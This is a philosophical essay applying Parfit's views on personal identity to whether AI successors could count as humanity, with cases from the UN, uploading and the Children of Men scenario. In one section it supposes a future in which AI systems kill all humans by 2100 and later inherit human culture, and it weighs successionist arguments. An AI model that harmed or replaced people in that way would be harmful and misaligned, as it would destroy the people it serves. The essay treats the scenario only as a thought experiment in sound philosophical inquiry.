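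Johnston can defend this without appealing to a further fact. In *Reasons and reductionism* (1992) he grants that many boundaries in ordinary life follow our deepest practical concerns rather than divisions in nature. He adds that when those concerns "stand the test of criticism", the boundaries are as deep as any. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal?*, also rejects the practical conclusions that Parfit draws from Reductionism. So someone who argues from above about AI successors must show that a concern for humanity as such would survive criticism, not just that people have it.

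Anyone who thinks the lower-level facts matter because humanity's survival matters must also say what they mean by humanity. Ord's definition would make moral agency important, while Finneron-Burns's would make human bodies important, so different futures would look disastrous under each. The obvious way to choose between the definitions is to ask whether moral agency or human bodies matter more, but that means comparing the lower-level facts, as Parfit recommends.

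This approach may give no guidance in the middle of the spectrum. If it is neither true nor false that humanity survives in case 50, there is no definite survival to make the links important. A defender could say that the links then matter in proportion to how nearly humanity survives. Parfit could say something very similar without mentioning survival.

### Yugoslavia and its seat

Kowalczyk agrees with Parfit that how we use some words cannot make a fact matter ultimately, but makes an exception for "literature or law". In law, a great deal can depend on whether one thing counts as the same as another. Parfit says little about such cases, except that a court would be making a mere decision if it counted a person as surviving so long as surgeons had replaced less than half of the body.

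Historians seldom have to decide whether a nation has survived. Parfit (1973) mentions the Norman Conquest, after which it may be unclear whether the same English nation survived. Once we know how far the conquest weakened each of the continuities, there is nothing left to know, and we can leave the question undecided. The United Nations could not do that with Yugoslavia in 1992, because it had to decide who could sit in Yugoslavia's seat.

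After four of Yugoslavia's six republics left the federation, the other two, Serbia and Montenegro, formed the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia in April 1992 and declared that it continued the old state's legal personality. They had somewhat less than half of its people and about two-fifths of its land. A few months earlier, Russia had taken over the Soviet Union's seat with about half of the Soviet population and no objection from any member, but Yugoslavia's neighbours objected to the Federal Republic's claim. In July an arbitration commission set up by the European Community found that the old Yugoslavia no longer existed. In September the Security Council said the same, and the General Assembly decided that the Federal Republic could not automatically continue the old membership, should apply for its own, and could not take part in the Assembly's work in the meantime.

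But a week later, the UN's chief lawyer explained that the Assembly had neither ended nor suspended Yugoslavia's membership. Yugoslavia's nameplate stayed in the Assembly hall, and its old flag still flew outside. Belgrade's diplomats kept their mission in New York and could still circulate documents. The Assembly also kept assigning Yugoslavia a share of the UN budget to pay.

The confusion reached the International Court of Justice, which is normally open only to states that have accepted its Statute, as all UN members have. Bosnia sued the Federal Republic for genocide in 1993, and in 1996 the Court ruled that it could hear the case. In 1999 the Federal Republic sued ten NATO countries for bombing it. After Slobodan Milošević fell from power, the new government gave up the claim to continue the old state, and the General Assembly admitted the Federal Republic as a new member on 1 November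 2000.

Belgrade now had a reason to reverse the position it had held for eight years. It argued that if it was a new member in 2000, it had not been a member in the 1990s, and the Court should reopen its 1996 ruling. The Court refused in 2003, describing the country's position between 1992 and 2000 as *sui generis*, or one of a kind. In 2004 it threw out the eight remaining cases against NATO countries because the Federal Republic had not been a member when it filed them. But in 2007 it held that its 1996 ruling was final, and found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. Bosnia could therefore sue the Federal Republic in the 1990s, even though the Federal Republic could not sue Belgium in the same decade.

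These rulings had serious consequences, yet they did not depend on any further discovery about Yugoslavia. Everyone knew which republics had left, who governed the others and what they claimed. The judges disagreed about what followed from UN resolutions and the Court's earlier decisions.

The consequences also did not all go the same way, which suggests that they mattered, not the verdict about identity. The Federal Republic lost its place in the Assembly but kept its mission. In 2008, in a case brought by Croatia, the Court treated the 1992 declaration as a promise to take on the old state's treaties, even though other countries had rejected the claim to continuity behind it. In 2001, all five countries that emerged from Yugoslavia agreed to divide its property as equal successors. A state can inherit duties and assets from another without being the same state. AI successors could likewise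 have to honour people's promises or look after a fund that people left, whether or not anyone counted them as humanity.

Suppose, though, that the Assembly had passed a resolution that affected no seat, treaty or bank account and said only that the new Yugoslavia was not the old one. Many people in Belgrade would still have felt insulted, and that would have mattered to some extent. But the insult, like the vote, would have been part of what happened, and it would have hurt just as much if the resolution had been wrong. Parfit can therefore accept that being declared the same matters, while still denying that being the same matters in itself.

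### Two interchangeable successors

The UN could consider differences between the republics, but sometimes two claimants have equally good credentials. In *A Structural Framework for Succession*, Shkrob (2026) examines what we can say about such cases before choosing a criterion of identity. The motivating examples are AI systems that engineers fine-tune or copy, but the framework is meant to cover institutions and biological lineages too.

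Shkrob separates structural continuation from recognition. A system passes through a series of states, such as saved versions, and each modification *f* leads from one state *x* to another state *y*. Every state has a set of features that somebody wants to track, such as honesty under pressure or the authority to act for a company. A relation *R* records which features at *y* are compatible descendants of which features at *x*. A feature may have no descendants, one or several. Over a whole history, Shkrob calls a feature dead if its line ever runs out, preserved if it has exactly one descendant at every stage, and diluted if it branches without running out. These classifications don't determine which descendant inherits the original's status, so a separate recognition criterion, *S*, marks a descendant as inscribed, excluded or undecided.

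A criterion is structural if it uses only this network of states and relations and ignores names. Let σ be any way of relabelling the network that leaves its structure exactly as it was, including its starting point and the set of features that need a decision. A structural criterion must then give the same result before and after the relabelling:

*S*(σ*x*, σγ) = *S*(*x*, γ), for every state *x* and feature γ.

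Suppose a feature has two descendants, δ₁ and δ₂, at *y*, and some σ swaps them while leaving the modification *f*, and therefore *y*, unchanged. Then *S*(*y*, δ₁) = *S*(σ*y*, σδ₁) = *S*(*y*, δ₂), so no structural rule *S* can recognise one descendant and exclude the other.

Shkrob gives an example from algebra. The expression *x*² + 1 has no simpler factors if we use only real numbers, but with complex numbers it splits into *x* − *i* and *x* + *i*. Swapping *i* and −*i* throughout leaves all the relations unchanged, so nothing in the structure makes one factor the true heir of the original expression.

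The result follows almost immediately from the definition of "structural", as Shkrob acknowledges. A structural rule can still recognise both descendants or neither, so the result does not show that recognition is impossible. A difficulty arises only if exactly one may inherit, and Shkrob points out that this requirement is normative, not structural. My Division has the same form, because nothing about the two survivors favours one over the other.

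Suppose that a company has authorised an AI agent to spend its money, and that two interchangeable copies replace the agent, only one of which may keep the authority. This description gives no basis for choosing between the copies, so somebody has to add one. Someone could describe the copies in more detail until a difference appeared, although this would not show that the difference ought to decide the matter. The company could adopt a rule based on something outside the description, such as which copy a certain deployment record names. Or it could change the question, for instance by considering only one copy.

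If human settlers lived on Mars while AI systems ran the Earth, a rule based on human births would count the Mars society as humanity, while a rule based on the old institutions might count the Earth society instead. Shkrob's result does not rule out either choice, because the two societies differ in structure, as civilizations usually do. But the framework does not recommend a rule, so its users have to supply their own.

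The result would apply if a society of AI successors copied itself exactly and sent one copy to each of two similar planets, and people had left an archive to "humanity's one successor". Both copies would have the same claim, and a court would need an outside rule, such as a coin toss, to award the archive. In Shkrob's agent example, the designated copy gains the authority to spend and the other loses it, but the decision does not change whatever honesty each copy has. Likewise, the coin toss would decide which society got the archive without making either more like us.

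## What becomes of each person's concern for their own survival?

Everyone expects to feel what happens to them tomorrow, though nobody will ever feel what it is like to be a civilization. That expectation is behind the most persistent objection to Parfit. If someone will be in agony tomorrow, either I will feel it or I won't. Hardly any difference could matter more to me, so it seems absurd to say that whether that person will be me is only a question about words.

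### Six operations and a torturer

Williams gave this objection its best-known form in *The Self and the Future* (1970). He imagines six operations on a person called A. The first wipes out A's memory. The second also changes A's character. The third adds false memories that fit nobody's life, and in the fourth the new memories and character match those of a real person, B. In the fifth, the operators copy them from B's brain and leave B unchanged. In the sixth, they also copy A's original memories and character into B.

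People who hear only about the sixth operation may say that A and B have swapped bodies, so A need not fear what happens next to A's old body. But suppose A knows that somebody is going to torture that body, and considers the operations in order. Amnesia would not protect A from the torture, and neither would a new character or a false belief about the past. Each operation seems to give A one more thing to dread without removing the reason to dread the pain.

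Parfit sharpens the case by having the pain start before the changes. He imagines a surgeon operating on him while he is conscious and in agony, and flipping three switches. The first removes his memories, the second makes him believe he is Napoleon, and the third gives him Napoleon's character. He might be in too much pain to notice any of this. It is hard to believe that he would cease to exist halfway through and that somebody else would feel the rest of the pain.

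One could reply that the operations are like the shades between orange and red, some of which are neither. Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (2023), a set of course notes, explains that Williams rejects the comparison because he thinks a person's existence is all or nothing. He argues for this by asking us to think about fear. I can fear a mild pain, or a pain that I have an even chance of escaping. But if it is indeterminate whether tomorrow's pain will be mine, I don't know what to expect, because I can't picture myself half feeling it.

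Parfit answers that a series of small steps can also support the opposite conclusion. Williams's series suggests that people can survive losing their whole psychology if they keep their bodies. The Physical Spectrum, in which surgeons replace more and more cells with duplicates, suggests that people can survive losing their bodies if they keep their psychology. In the Combined Spectrum they lose both, and nobody survives to the end. So either a few cells and one small psychological change determine whether someone will feel the agony, or in some cases "I shall feel it" is neither true nor false.

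The agony is still real in a middle case. The patient can know in advance that someone will feel it, and what mixture of old and new cells and memories that person will have. Parfit denies only that there is a further fact about whether that person will be the patient.

He also accepts that "me or someone else" often marks a real difference. If two people are in a dentist's waiting room, it matters which of them gets the drill. Nearly every case anyone has faced is of this kind, which helps explain why the objection is so convincing. Our emotions may have no suitable response to the other cases. Parfit adds that evolution would have favoured animals with a special concern for their own future whether or not that concern was justified, so the fact that we all have it is no evidence that it is justified.

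Parfit himself never quite lost the conviction. He compares it to looking down from a window at the top of a skyscraper and being afraid even though he knows he is in no danger. He found that he could believe the Reductionist view, at least while he was thinking about the arguments, though the philosopher Thomas Nagel had once claimed that nobody really could.

### Talking to a replica

His view is even harder to accept in what he calls the Branch-Line Case. A new kind of Teletransporter scans travellers without destroying them. A man presses the button, walks out of the cubicle on Earth, and learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within days. The machine on Mars has built his replica, and they talk by video link. The replica loves the man's wife, promises to look after his children, and can finish his book as well as he could, but feels nothing when the man pinches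 himself.

The man and his replica are clearly two people, and the man is about to die. In *A Response*, Parfit distinguishes two kinds of concern that the man might have about his own future. Derivative concern results from his caring about other things. He wants to stay alive to protect his family and achieve his ambitions, and the replica can do nearly all of that for him. He also has direct concern, such as the fear of pain and death, which the replica does little to relieve. Most people would say his prospect is nearly as bad as ordinary death.

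Parfit thinks that dying while a replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival. He defends this by describing a sleeping pill he had taken, which erases all memory of about the last half hour before sleep. Nothing he thinks or decides in that time reaches the person who wakes up, so if he solves a practical problem he has to write himself a letter. He once found such a letter under his razor and had no memory of writing it. For that half hour he was on a short branch of his own life, like the dying man in the Branch-Line Case, and nobody would call the end of that branch a death. But he admits that the Branch-Line Case is one of the cases where his view is hardest to believe. He also thinks the length of the overlap matters. If the replica had already lived a separate life for forty years, having it would be better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as surviving.

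Comparing survival with replication can also lower our opinion of survival. If being replicated is about as good as surviving, then surviving is no better than being destroyed and replicated. I wouldn't fearfully anticipate a pain that my replica would feel after my death. But on Parfit's view my relation to myself tomorrow is no closer than my relation to that replica, so perhaps I shouldn't fearfully anticipate my own pain either. Parfit reports that going over the arguments stunned his direct concern until he forgot them again. He expected derivative concern to be unaffected.

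### How much concern is left?

According to what Parfit calls the Extreme Claim, if Reductionism is true, nobody has a reason to be specially concerned about their own future. Butler and Swinburne use a similar claim to criticize Reductionism, but some Reductionists accept it. John Perry thinks that I have some reason to prevent a stranger's pain, and no further reason to prevent my own future pain unless it would interfere with my present projects. Ehring similarly holds that no relation to a future person gives anyone a basic reason for special concern. According to the Moderate Claim, the psychological links between me and a future person do give me a reason for special concern, even though no further fact lies behind them.

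Parfit looks for an argument that would settle the matter and criticises his own attempts. He had once compared the further fact to the sun and the psychological links to a daytime moon, which might dominate the sky once the sun had set. But someone who thinks that only the further fact gives us reasons can reply that night is still not day. Parfit also considers the argument that we have reasons to care specially about our children, although we are not identical with them. But we would still have to explain why anybody should care now about what happens to the children later. And while a parent may be more distressed by a daughter's coming operation than by their own, they don't anticipate feeling the knife in hers. Perhaps only a further fact could justify anticipation. Parfit concludes that both claims are defensible and that he knows of no argument that refutes either.

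Even someone who accepts the Extreme Claim gives up only *special* concern for their own survival. If something were about to kill everyone on Earth, they would have no more reason to prevent their own death than a stranger's, but they would still have a reason to prevent eight billion deaths.

Some philosophers think the very fact that something will happen to me gives me a reason to care about it. *Self Matters* (Guillot and O'Brien 2023) starts from a case in which I am one of ten participants in a drug trial. One of us has taken the active drug and the rest a placebo. Halfway through, the scientists discover that the drug will very probably paralyse whoever took it. I feel sorry for that person. Then I learn that it was me, and my reaction is of a different kind. Kieran Setiya, whose 2015 article *Self Matters* answers, recognises this reaction but denies that "it will happen to me" is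 a reason in its own right. He grants that I know one person's thoughts first-hand, but asks why that should make me care so much about that person. He thinks I may love myself because I am human, which is also a good enough reason to love anyone else.

Guillot and O'Brien reply that I act as this person, as well as knowing them in a special way. Setiya had allowed that this might give me a reason to look after myself, but only as one looks after a tool. They answer that people are not normally their own tools. A woman with a paralysed hand might use it as a tool by picking it up with her other hand to press keys, but she just moves the other hand. They also argue that anyone who chooses ends, and tools to reach them, has to take their own valuing seriously if anything else is to have value for them. So each agent has a reason to care about what happens to them because it happens to them,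 though it need not matter more than what happens to others. They borrow Richard Wollheim's point that insuring my house and not yours doesn't show that I would prefer yours to burn if there were a fire.

If this is right, a Reductionist can reject the Extreme Claim without believing in a further fact, because it is an ordinary fact that somebody chooses and acts. But the argument starts from the agent who is acting now. Guillot and O'Brien extend it to the future by observing that we can foresee that later events will one day be "now" and that we will care about them then. This assumes it is settled which later person will be us. Nobody in the drug trial doubts which later person they will be, but the patient in the middle of the Combined Spectrum does, and that patient's reason for concern would be as indeterminate as the identity it depends on.

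### Three ways to reach a world without humans

Suppose that in 2300 a society of AI systems has human laws, literature and science, but no human beings. The systems might have killed everyone in 2100. Or people might have stopped having children and lived out their lives in comfort. Or each person might have gradually become a machine, or had their mind copied into one.

The first two histories could end in the same society, with the same culture, and someone who knew every fact about either could still leave open whether that society was humanity. But the histories differ in what happens to a woman who is thirty in 2100. She dies at thirty in one and perhaps at ninety in the other. In both, she is dead by 2300. The successors may know her poems by heart, but none of them remembers living through her childhood or carries on with her plans.

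In Parfit's later and wider sense, even the question of whether she has survived is empty for someone who knows all the other facts. But the answer is plain, and no decision about the word "person" could reasonably change it. Victims of a massacre are dead even if their killers carry on their culture. So it would be a bad mistake to argue that people have nothing to fear from being replaced because it is only a matter of words whether their successors are "us".

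Self-concern gives people much less reason to object to the second history, because nobody in it dies any sooner. The last generation would have derivative worries about who would nurse them and finish their work, but AI systems might be able to do both. Some people would also want children and not have them. If anything else is wrong with this history, it has to do with people's attachment to humanity as a group or the value of what comes afterwards, rather than anyone's fear for themselves.

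### Slivers of a person

The line between these histories and the third is not perfectly sharp. Parfit found some comfort in the thought that his death would break only the more direct links between his experiences and later ones. People would still remember him, and his advice would still affect what they did. Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, go further, suggesting that "slivers" of a person can pass to others. If a reader sincerely adopts a writer's beliefs from their book, a little of what made up the writer continues in the reader. A chatbot built from someone's writings and messages might pass on more.

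Strasser and other researchers built such a chatbot of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, with his consent, by training the language model GPT-3 on his work. Even experts found it difficult to tell its answers from his, and people who weren't philosophers did no better than chance. Karpus and Strasser leave open whether a psychological link requires consciousness. If it does, a "zombie" replica, which feels nothing, can't itself continue anyone, though it can still pass slivers on to people who are conscious. If it doesn't, such a replica might carry a sliver itself.

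AI successors that had learned from human writing might carry slivers of millions of authors. This doesn't make the first two histories any less deadly because, as Karpus and Strasser say, slivers do not add up to a person. They wonder whether their view is absurd, since it seems to imply that parts of Jesus and Muhammad survive in their followers. One can accept that such influence is real and still doubt that "personhood" is a good name for it.

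But they also expect cases in between, where a replica is so detailed that there is no definite answer to whether the person has continued. If the last generation left replicas of that quality, the second history would begin to turn into the third. The first might too, if the killers later rebuilt their victims from stored data. A group of artists in Berlin has already used one woman's Google searches to re-enact five years of her life on film, and she found it strikingly accurate in many places. A film is far less than a mind, though, and even a perfect reconstruction would not undo the terror of the killing.

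### Replacement by degrees

In the third history, whether each person has survived may be as open a question as whether humanity has. Suppose surgeons replace one per cent of a woman's brain with a silicon circuit that does the same job, then another one per cent, until none of the original is left. David Chalmers argues that she would survive. If losing the first one per cent killed her, the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing all of us without our knowing it. Each later step is like the first. He adds that if she survives the gradual replacement, she should also survive one that takes seconds.

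Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, replies that people could probably also survive having one per cent of their brains replaced by a Lego brick, but nobody concludes that they could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Unlike the brick, the circuits do the work of the lost cells, but this difference matters only if we already assume that doing the same work is enough for being the same person. There is also a case against survival. If a machine copied the woman's mind and left her alive, the copy wouldn't be her, and it is hard to see how killing her could make it her.

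A Reductionist can accept Weir's criticisms and still deny that any fact remains hidden. The woman survives all the operations on a psychological criterion but not on a physical one, under which there may be no answer to whether she still exists somewhere around the fiftieth operation. On either criterion, she can know in advance how much of her brain the surgeons will replace and what she will remember afterwards. This assumes that the circuits are conscious. If they are not, her experiences will fade out during the operations. Whether that will happen is a question of fact, and she has every reason to ask it first.

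The question can also have a clear answer when people are copied. Suppose machines copied everyone in 2100 without harming them, and the originals died of old age over the following eighty years. Each original would be on what Parfit calls a branch line, and a very long one. By Parfit's standard, a copy that had lived separately for decades would be a poor substitute for survival, and a dying man of ninety would have good reason to say that the copy was someone else.

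Weir's main target is transhumanism, the movement to overcome ageing and death through technology, in some versions by moving people into computers. Its supporters say people should want this because they would escape death and live far better lives. According to Weir, that makes sense only if personal identity matters, and so, if Parfit is right, only if identity is a further fact. But when sceptics ask why the upload would be the same person, transhumanists answer that a person is just a pattern of memories and dispositions, which is a Reductionist view. They therefore rely on one account of identity when they argue that uploading is desirable and a different one when they argue that it is possible.

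One way out of Weir's dilemma is to value the pattern because survival has turned out to consist in it. Ernest Sosa compares this to someone who loves cubes but doesn't care about square faces. If they learn that a cube is a solid with six square faces, they should start caring about such solids, not stop caring about cubes. Weir answers with someone who values amethyst because they believe it magically prevents drunkenness. If they learn that it is only violet quartz, they can reasonably lose interest. Which comparison fits probably depends on the person. Sosa's fits someone who wanted to survive whatever survival turned out to be, and Weir's fits someone who wanted a further fact and has learned that there isn't one. This is much the same stalemate as between the Moderate and Extreme Claims, and as long as the Moderate Claim is defensible, Weir's dilemma does not rule out every hope of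 uploading.

A better objection, from Weir, is that if psychological links are what matter, people should want enhancements that keep those links strong, and the more radical transformations transhumanists hope for would weaken them. An upload that spent a thousand years becoming vastly more intelligent might have less in common with the woman who was uploaded than her sister does. She could reasonably care about the first few decades of the upload's life as her own, and about the rest much as she cares about the lives of strangers.

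People's concern for their own survival is therefore compatible with the claim that it is an empty question whether AI successors would be humanity. But that concern limits what anyone can infer from the claim, because the same society of AI successors could come after a massacre or after billions of peaceful deaths.

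## Can people reasonably want the future to be humanity's own?

If people stopped having children and AI systems looked after the last generation, nobody would die early. Many people would still hate the prospect, because they want there to be people after them, even people they will never meet. Their concern is for humanity as a group, and Parfit's argument seems to threaten it. If there is no further fact about whether a future society is humanity, it is hard to see what someone who wants humanity to continue is hoping for.

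In his review of *Reasons and Persons*, Adams defended people's concern for themselves against a similar challenge, without relying on a further fact. He also sketched a view of humanity's future that does not rely on one.

### Caring without a further fact

Parfit thinks that if personal identity is less deep than most of us believe, caring less about it becomes more plausible. Adams asks who ever based their concern for their own future on a theory of identity. People care about themselves and those they love without first arguing that they should, and Parfit agrees that love doesn't need reasons. Adams quotes the philosopher Susan Wolf, who reported that Parfit had convinced her of Reductionism and that she was no less interested in persons than before.

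Wolf suggests looking at what this interest contributes to our "form of life", the practices we live by, such as bringing up children. A small child has only weak psychological links to the adult they will become. If concern may fade as those links weaken, parents have little reason to make a child they love unhappy for the sake of an adult they hardly care about. But parents take on the child's whole life as a project. Adams thinks he learned to see his own life this way because it was his parents' project first. People who see their lives this way can marry, take out a thirty-year mortgage or begin research that will last twenty years.

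Parfit replied to Wolf that a desire can have good effects and still be irrational. For example, it would be irrational not to care what happens to you on future Tuesdays, even if this indifference somehow did you good. So Adams relies less on good effects than on whether the concern makes sense within the practices it belongs to. People can use it to interpret their lives, make plausible judgements, and pursue their projects with some hope of success. He claims only that this creates a strong presumption in favour of the concern. It might also be rational to live in some radically different way, if anyone could.

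### The future as a shared project

Parfit wanted a theory of future generations that could rank possible futures by how well people would live in them, even if entirely different people would exist in each. Adams prefers to start from people's commitment to the future of humanity as "a vast project, or network of overlapping projects". These projects include making society more just and peaceful, and the search for scientific and philosophical understanding, which may never end. They also include artistic and cultural traditions, with all their accidents of history. People are also interested in the lives of their children and grandchildren, and hope that those grandchildren will have grandchildren of their own to care about.

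In these projects, continuity matters as well as quality of life. Adams thinks the shape of human history is interesting in itself, like the shape of a person's life, and that we miss this if we only ask how well people are living at a given moment. He makes a related point with one of Parfit's puzzles. Two peoples live on separate continents and don't know about each other, and one lives twice as well as the other. Suppose one people dies out, perhaps because everyone chooses celibacy, while the other doubles in number. Afterwards there are as many people as before, and on average they live slightly better. Adams thinks we could plausibly call this a change for the worse if the richer people survive. If the poorer people survive, he finds it very hard to say whether it is. A peaceful replacement of humans by AI systems that lived slightly better would raise the same difficulty.

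Parfit could accept nearly all of this. A physicist who wants the search for a theory to go on wants later researchers to read the earlier papers, take up their problems and correct their mistakes. Those are facts about continuity. If someone asked whether the later work was really the same project, the physicist could describe what the later researchers did and would not need to add anything.

People might even care more about continuity once they know that it consists only in such links. Adams mentions the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, who thought that people remain the same self, in the sense that matters, only by taking responsibility for their past and renewing their commitments. Kierkegaard considered this the most precious achievement. Someone could value a tradition of inquiry in the same way, because it will stop if nobody keeps it up.

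Adams thinks we owe the human project some loyalty, and that visitors from another planet who understood it would owe it respect. He does not argue for this in the review. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett felt much the same attachment to the human project but didn't regard it as a moral obligation.

### When the circumstances change

Adams concedes that if people often divided in two or fused with one another, it might no longer make sense to regard a past or a future as belonging to someone in the way we do now. He also says that a radical enough loss of psychological links might put a possible future outside a person's project. In a footnote, he adds that the usual concern might become irrational if the earlier stages of a person had no influence on the later ones.

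He is talking about persons, but the concession seems to apply to humanity too. In case 100, the successors have inherited nothing from us, so it would make no sense to see their science as a continuation of ours. Case 50, where half the minds are artificial, is less clear. Its inhabitants might work alongside systems that run in a thousand copies, merge with each other and last for centuries, so "the next generation" might not mean much there. A physicist in that world who sorted every discovery into human and artificial might seem as odd as one today who sorted theorems by nationality.

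AI succession could therefore be the kind of change Adams has in mind, at least for the people and systems living after it. It doesn't follow that people living before it should stop caring. Adams says that if we value our present form of life, we have a reason to prevent division and fusion from becoming common. By the same reasoning, people who value a world of human generations have a reason to keep it, even if they accept that their concern would make little sense to those who come later. A speaker of a dying language can reasonably try to save it while knowing that great-grandchildren who never learn it won't miss it.

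A slow succession is a harder case. Each generation would grow up with practices that had changed a little, and might have slightly less reason than its parents to resist the next change. There might be no decade in which the concern plainly stopped making sense.

### The last generation

In *The Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler (2012) asks how much people already depend on others coming after them. He borrows the premise of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no one has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Everyone can still live a normal lifespan. Scheffler, like James, expects that such a world would be full of apathy and despair, and that many activities would come to seem pointless. Cancer researchers would have no future patients, and a historian might come to doubt the value of a planned study of Bulgarian military history.

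Scheffler compares the infertile world with our own, where everyone now alive will also be dead before very long, yet world leaders don't treat this as a crisis. The only difference is that in the infertile world nobody new will be born. If people would find that catastrophic, then in some respects they care more about the existence of strangers not yet born than about their own survival. Scheffler admits he is guessing how people would react. He also allows that they might be wrong to lose confidence in some activities, and he expects friendship and relief from severe pain would still matter to them.

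Scheffler imagines that robots will take care of the last generation, to test whether those people would fear only a lonely and helpless old age. He finds it incredible that this care would make people calm about the end of humanity. AI successors might also continue the Bulgarian history, although a cure for cancer would be of little use to them.

In a footnote, Scheffler asks whether a new species of nonhuman persons could take our place. He thinks this might be some consolation, depending on what the species was like and how its history related to ours. But he doubts that it would seem as good as our own survival, partly because it probably wouldn't give us a "personalized relation to the future". People who expect their friends or their nation to outlive them can imagine themselves at home in the world after their deaths, as if the future were a party they had to leave early rather than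 a gathering of strangers.

Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, stresses the chain of human generations, each of which produces the next. Crocker (2021), in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, replies that most of Scheffler's reasons for caring about this chain are really about culture. Suppose that aliens kidnap the residents of Calgary and raise their descendants to know nothing about Earth. The descendants are human, and we might still wish them well, but they don't share any of our projects. Now suppose that other aliens crash-land among the last ageing humans and eagerly learn everything they can. They argue about whether Hamlet was mad, and one of them helps a man with his collection of beer bottle caps. Crocker thinks the humans would then regret their coming extinction less. In Crocker's view, whether AI heirs could console them in the same way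 would depend almost entirely on whether AI can be conscious.

Scheffler and Crocker disagree about whether birth or culture matters more, but both birth and culture are ways for successors to be continuous with us. Parfit's argument gives neither Scheffler nor Crocker a reason to stop caring about that continuity.

### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. He thinks we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to us. A widow might value her wedding ring in both ways, and would not exchange it for a finer one. *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that includes Cohen's essay, notes that the bias is not absolute.

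Cohen's view looks harder for Parfit to accommodate, because valuing a thing as the particular thing it is sounds like valuing numerical identity. Someone who loves a Rembrandt would not accept a perfect copy. But the two paintings differ in their history, since Rembrandt painted only one of them. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that historical significance can explain many cases like Cohen's, although we may still feel a stronger reason to preserve historic things than to create new ones. If restorers had repainted half of the Rembrandt, its owner could still treasure the strokes Rembrandt made, and would learn nothing more about them from being told whether it was still the same painting.

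Cohen's bias most clearly supports preserving the people, languages and institutions that exist now. Future humans don't exist yet, and every generation replaces the one before. Someone who uses the bias to argue for more human generations must therefore want to preserve something that lasts through replacement, such as a language, a family or a species, and it lasts through the links between its stages. The bias also wouldn't always favour humans. Members of an AI society that had existed for five hundred years would have the same kind of reason to keep it, even if a better human society could replace it.

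### Preferring one's own kind

Successionism is the view that AI replacing humanity would be acceptable or good, at least under some conditions. Successionists usually argue that the outcome would be good. Some opponents reply that they simply prefer their own kind, as they prefer their own family. They would not agree to have their relatives sterilised so that kinder and cleverer strangers could replace them, and they don't think they need a theory of value to refuse. They may still accept very slow change, as long as each generation descends from the last and approves of the next.

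One reply is that a preference is not justified just because it comes naturally. Evolution has also given people an urge to hurt their rivals, which most of us try to resist. That is true, but opponents of successionism don't have to appeal to biology. They can say, with Adams, that love for particular people does not need a prior justification. Successionists can also reply that people's affections change. People come to love adopted children as their own, and might come to love AI successors as much as grandchildren. But the possibility that I will one day love someone else doesn't give me a reason to abandon my family now.

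Approval by each generation is a weaker safeguard than it seems. People often come to endorse changes in themselves that they would once have fought, so even if every generation approves of the changes made in its time, the long-run result could be almost anything, including a future that would horrify the first generation. Opponents of successionism who accept changes approved in this way should say which features of human life they want those changes to preserve.

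Parfit's argument does not undermine this preference either. Kinship consists in births, upbringing and shared lives, and a parent can love a child without any further fact about the family beyond these.

### Changing only the word

To check whether someone cares about AI successors' links to humanity or about something else, we can start with a complete description of some successors, including who built them, what they learned from people, which projects they continue and whether they feel anything. We then ask whether the person's concern would change if all of this stayed the same and the only difference was whether the word "human" correctly applied to them.

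The change must not affect how anyone treats the successors, for instance by giving them votes. If a bilingual person felt relieved when thinking in English and grief-stricken when thinking in French, because the two languages' words for "human" covered slightly different things, that person would be upset about a word.

Bennett passes most clearly, because his wish for humanity to continue does not depend on how words are defined. In a passage that Crocker quotes, he calls it a "strong, personal, unprincipled preference". He explains that he wants there to be animals descended from members of his species, rather than animals that fit some general description, and he gestures towards all the humans around him to show whom he means.

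Adams passes because he cares about shared projects and how they continue. Scheffler passes because he wants people to be born and to inherit what we value. He imagines offering the last generation a drug that would make them falsely believe humanity had a future. They would not expect the drug to make their work worthwhile again, and voting to call the caregiver robots human would presumably do even less to make it so. Cohen passes if he values particular things for their history, and Finneron-Burns can pass by saying that human bodies matter to her whatever we call them.

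Someone who wants "humanity as such" to survive fails the test if their feelings would change when only the word changed. So does a successionist who already knows all about the successors but takes comfort only in hearing that they "will still be humanity". But for someone who believes that God gives humans a special nature, "human" refers to a fact that the description left out, so the test has not kept everything fixed.

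### Is it like favouring one's own race?

Passing the test doesn't make a concern defensible. A racist can pass it, because skin colour and ancestry are real, and a racist's feelings need not depend on the word "white". Adams's appeal to a form of life doesn't exclude racism either. People in a caste society could plan their marriages and careers around caste, and may have found the concept worked well enough.

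Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice* is the best-known attempt to explain the difference. Williams denies that there is a cosmic point of view, so people who favour humans need only mean that humans matter more to us. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we try to rescue them without asking about their mental abilities. "It's a human being" is enough of a reason. By contrast, racists who had to justify themselves usually fell back on false claims about the intelligence or morals of the people they excluded.

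Williams adds that the only question about other animals is how we should treat them, because they cannot argue with us about it. But a white man who thinks the only question about people of other races is how to treat them is already prejudiced.

Neither difference settles the matter for AI successors. Some racists say only that they prefer their own people, and their honesty hardly excuses them. And AI successors could argue with us. *A Sensible Speciesism?* defends Williams's conclusions against the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who objects that Williams underestimates how similar speciesism is to racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is.

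Williams saw that meeting beings who could answer back would raise a new kind of question. He imagines benevolent aliens, much better than we are at running peaceful societies, who offer to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our culture. Some people collaborate and others resist under the banner "Defend humanity". Williams thinks the resisters are appealing to an ethical idea we already have, loyalty to one's species. He then supposes the aliens decide that things will never improve in this part of the universe until we are gone. People who have tried to give up every human prejudice might have to agree, and Williams thinks "Which side are you on?" is the only question left to ask them.

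That last case is a weak test of group loyalty, because people facing death have reasons to resist that have nothing to do with their species, and an alien could side with them. The aliens who only want to manage us are a better test. The course notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* object that even there, we need to know which group loyalties are acceptable. Williams compares species loyalty to the loyalty of Basque separatists, and he admits that such feelings often come with lies about differences and with violence.

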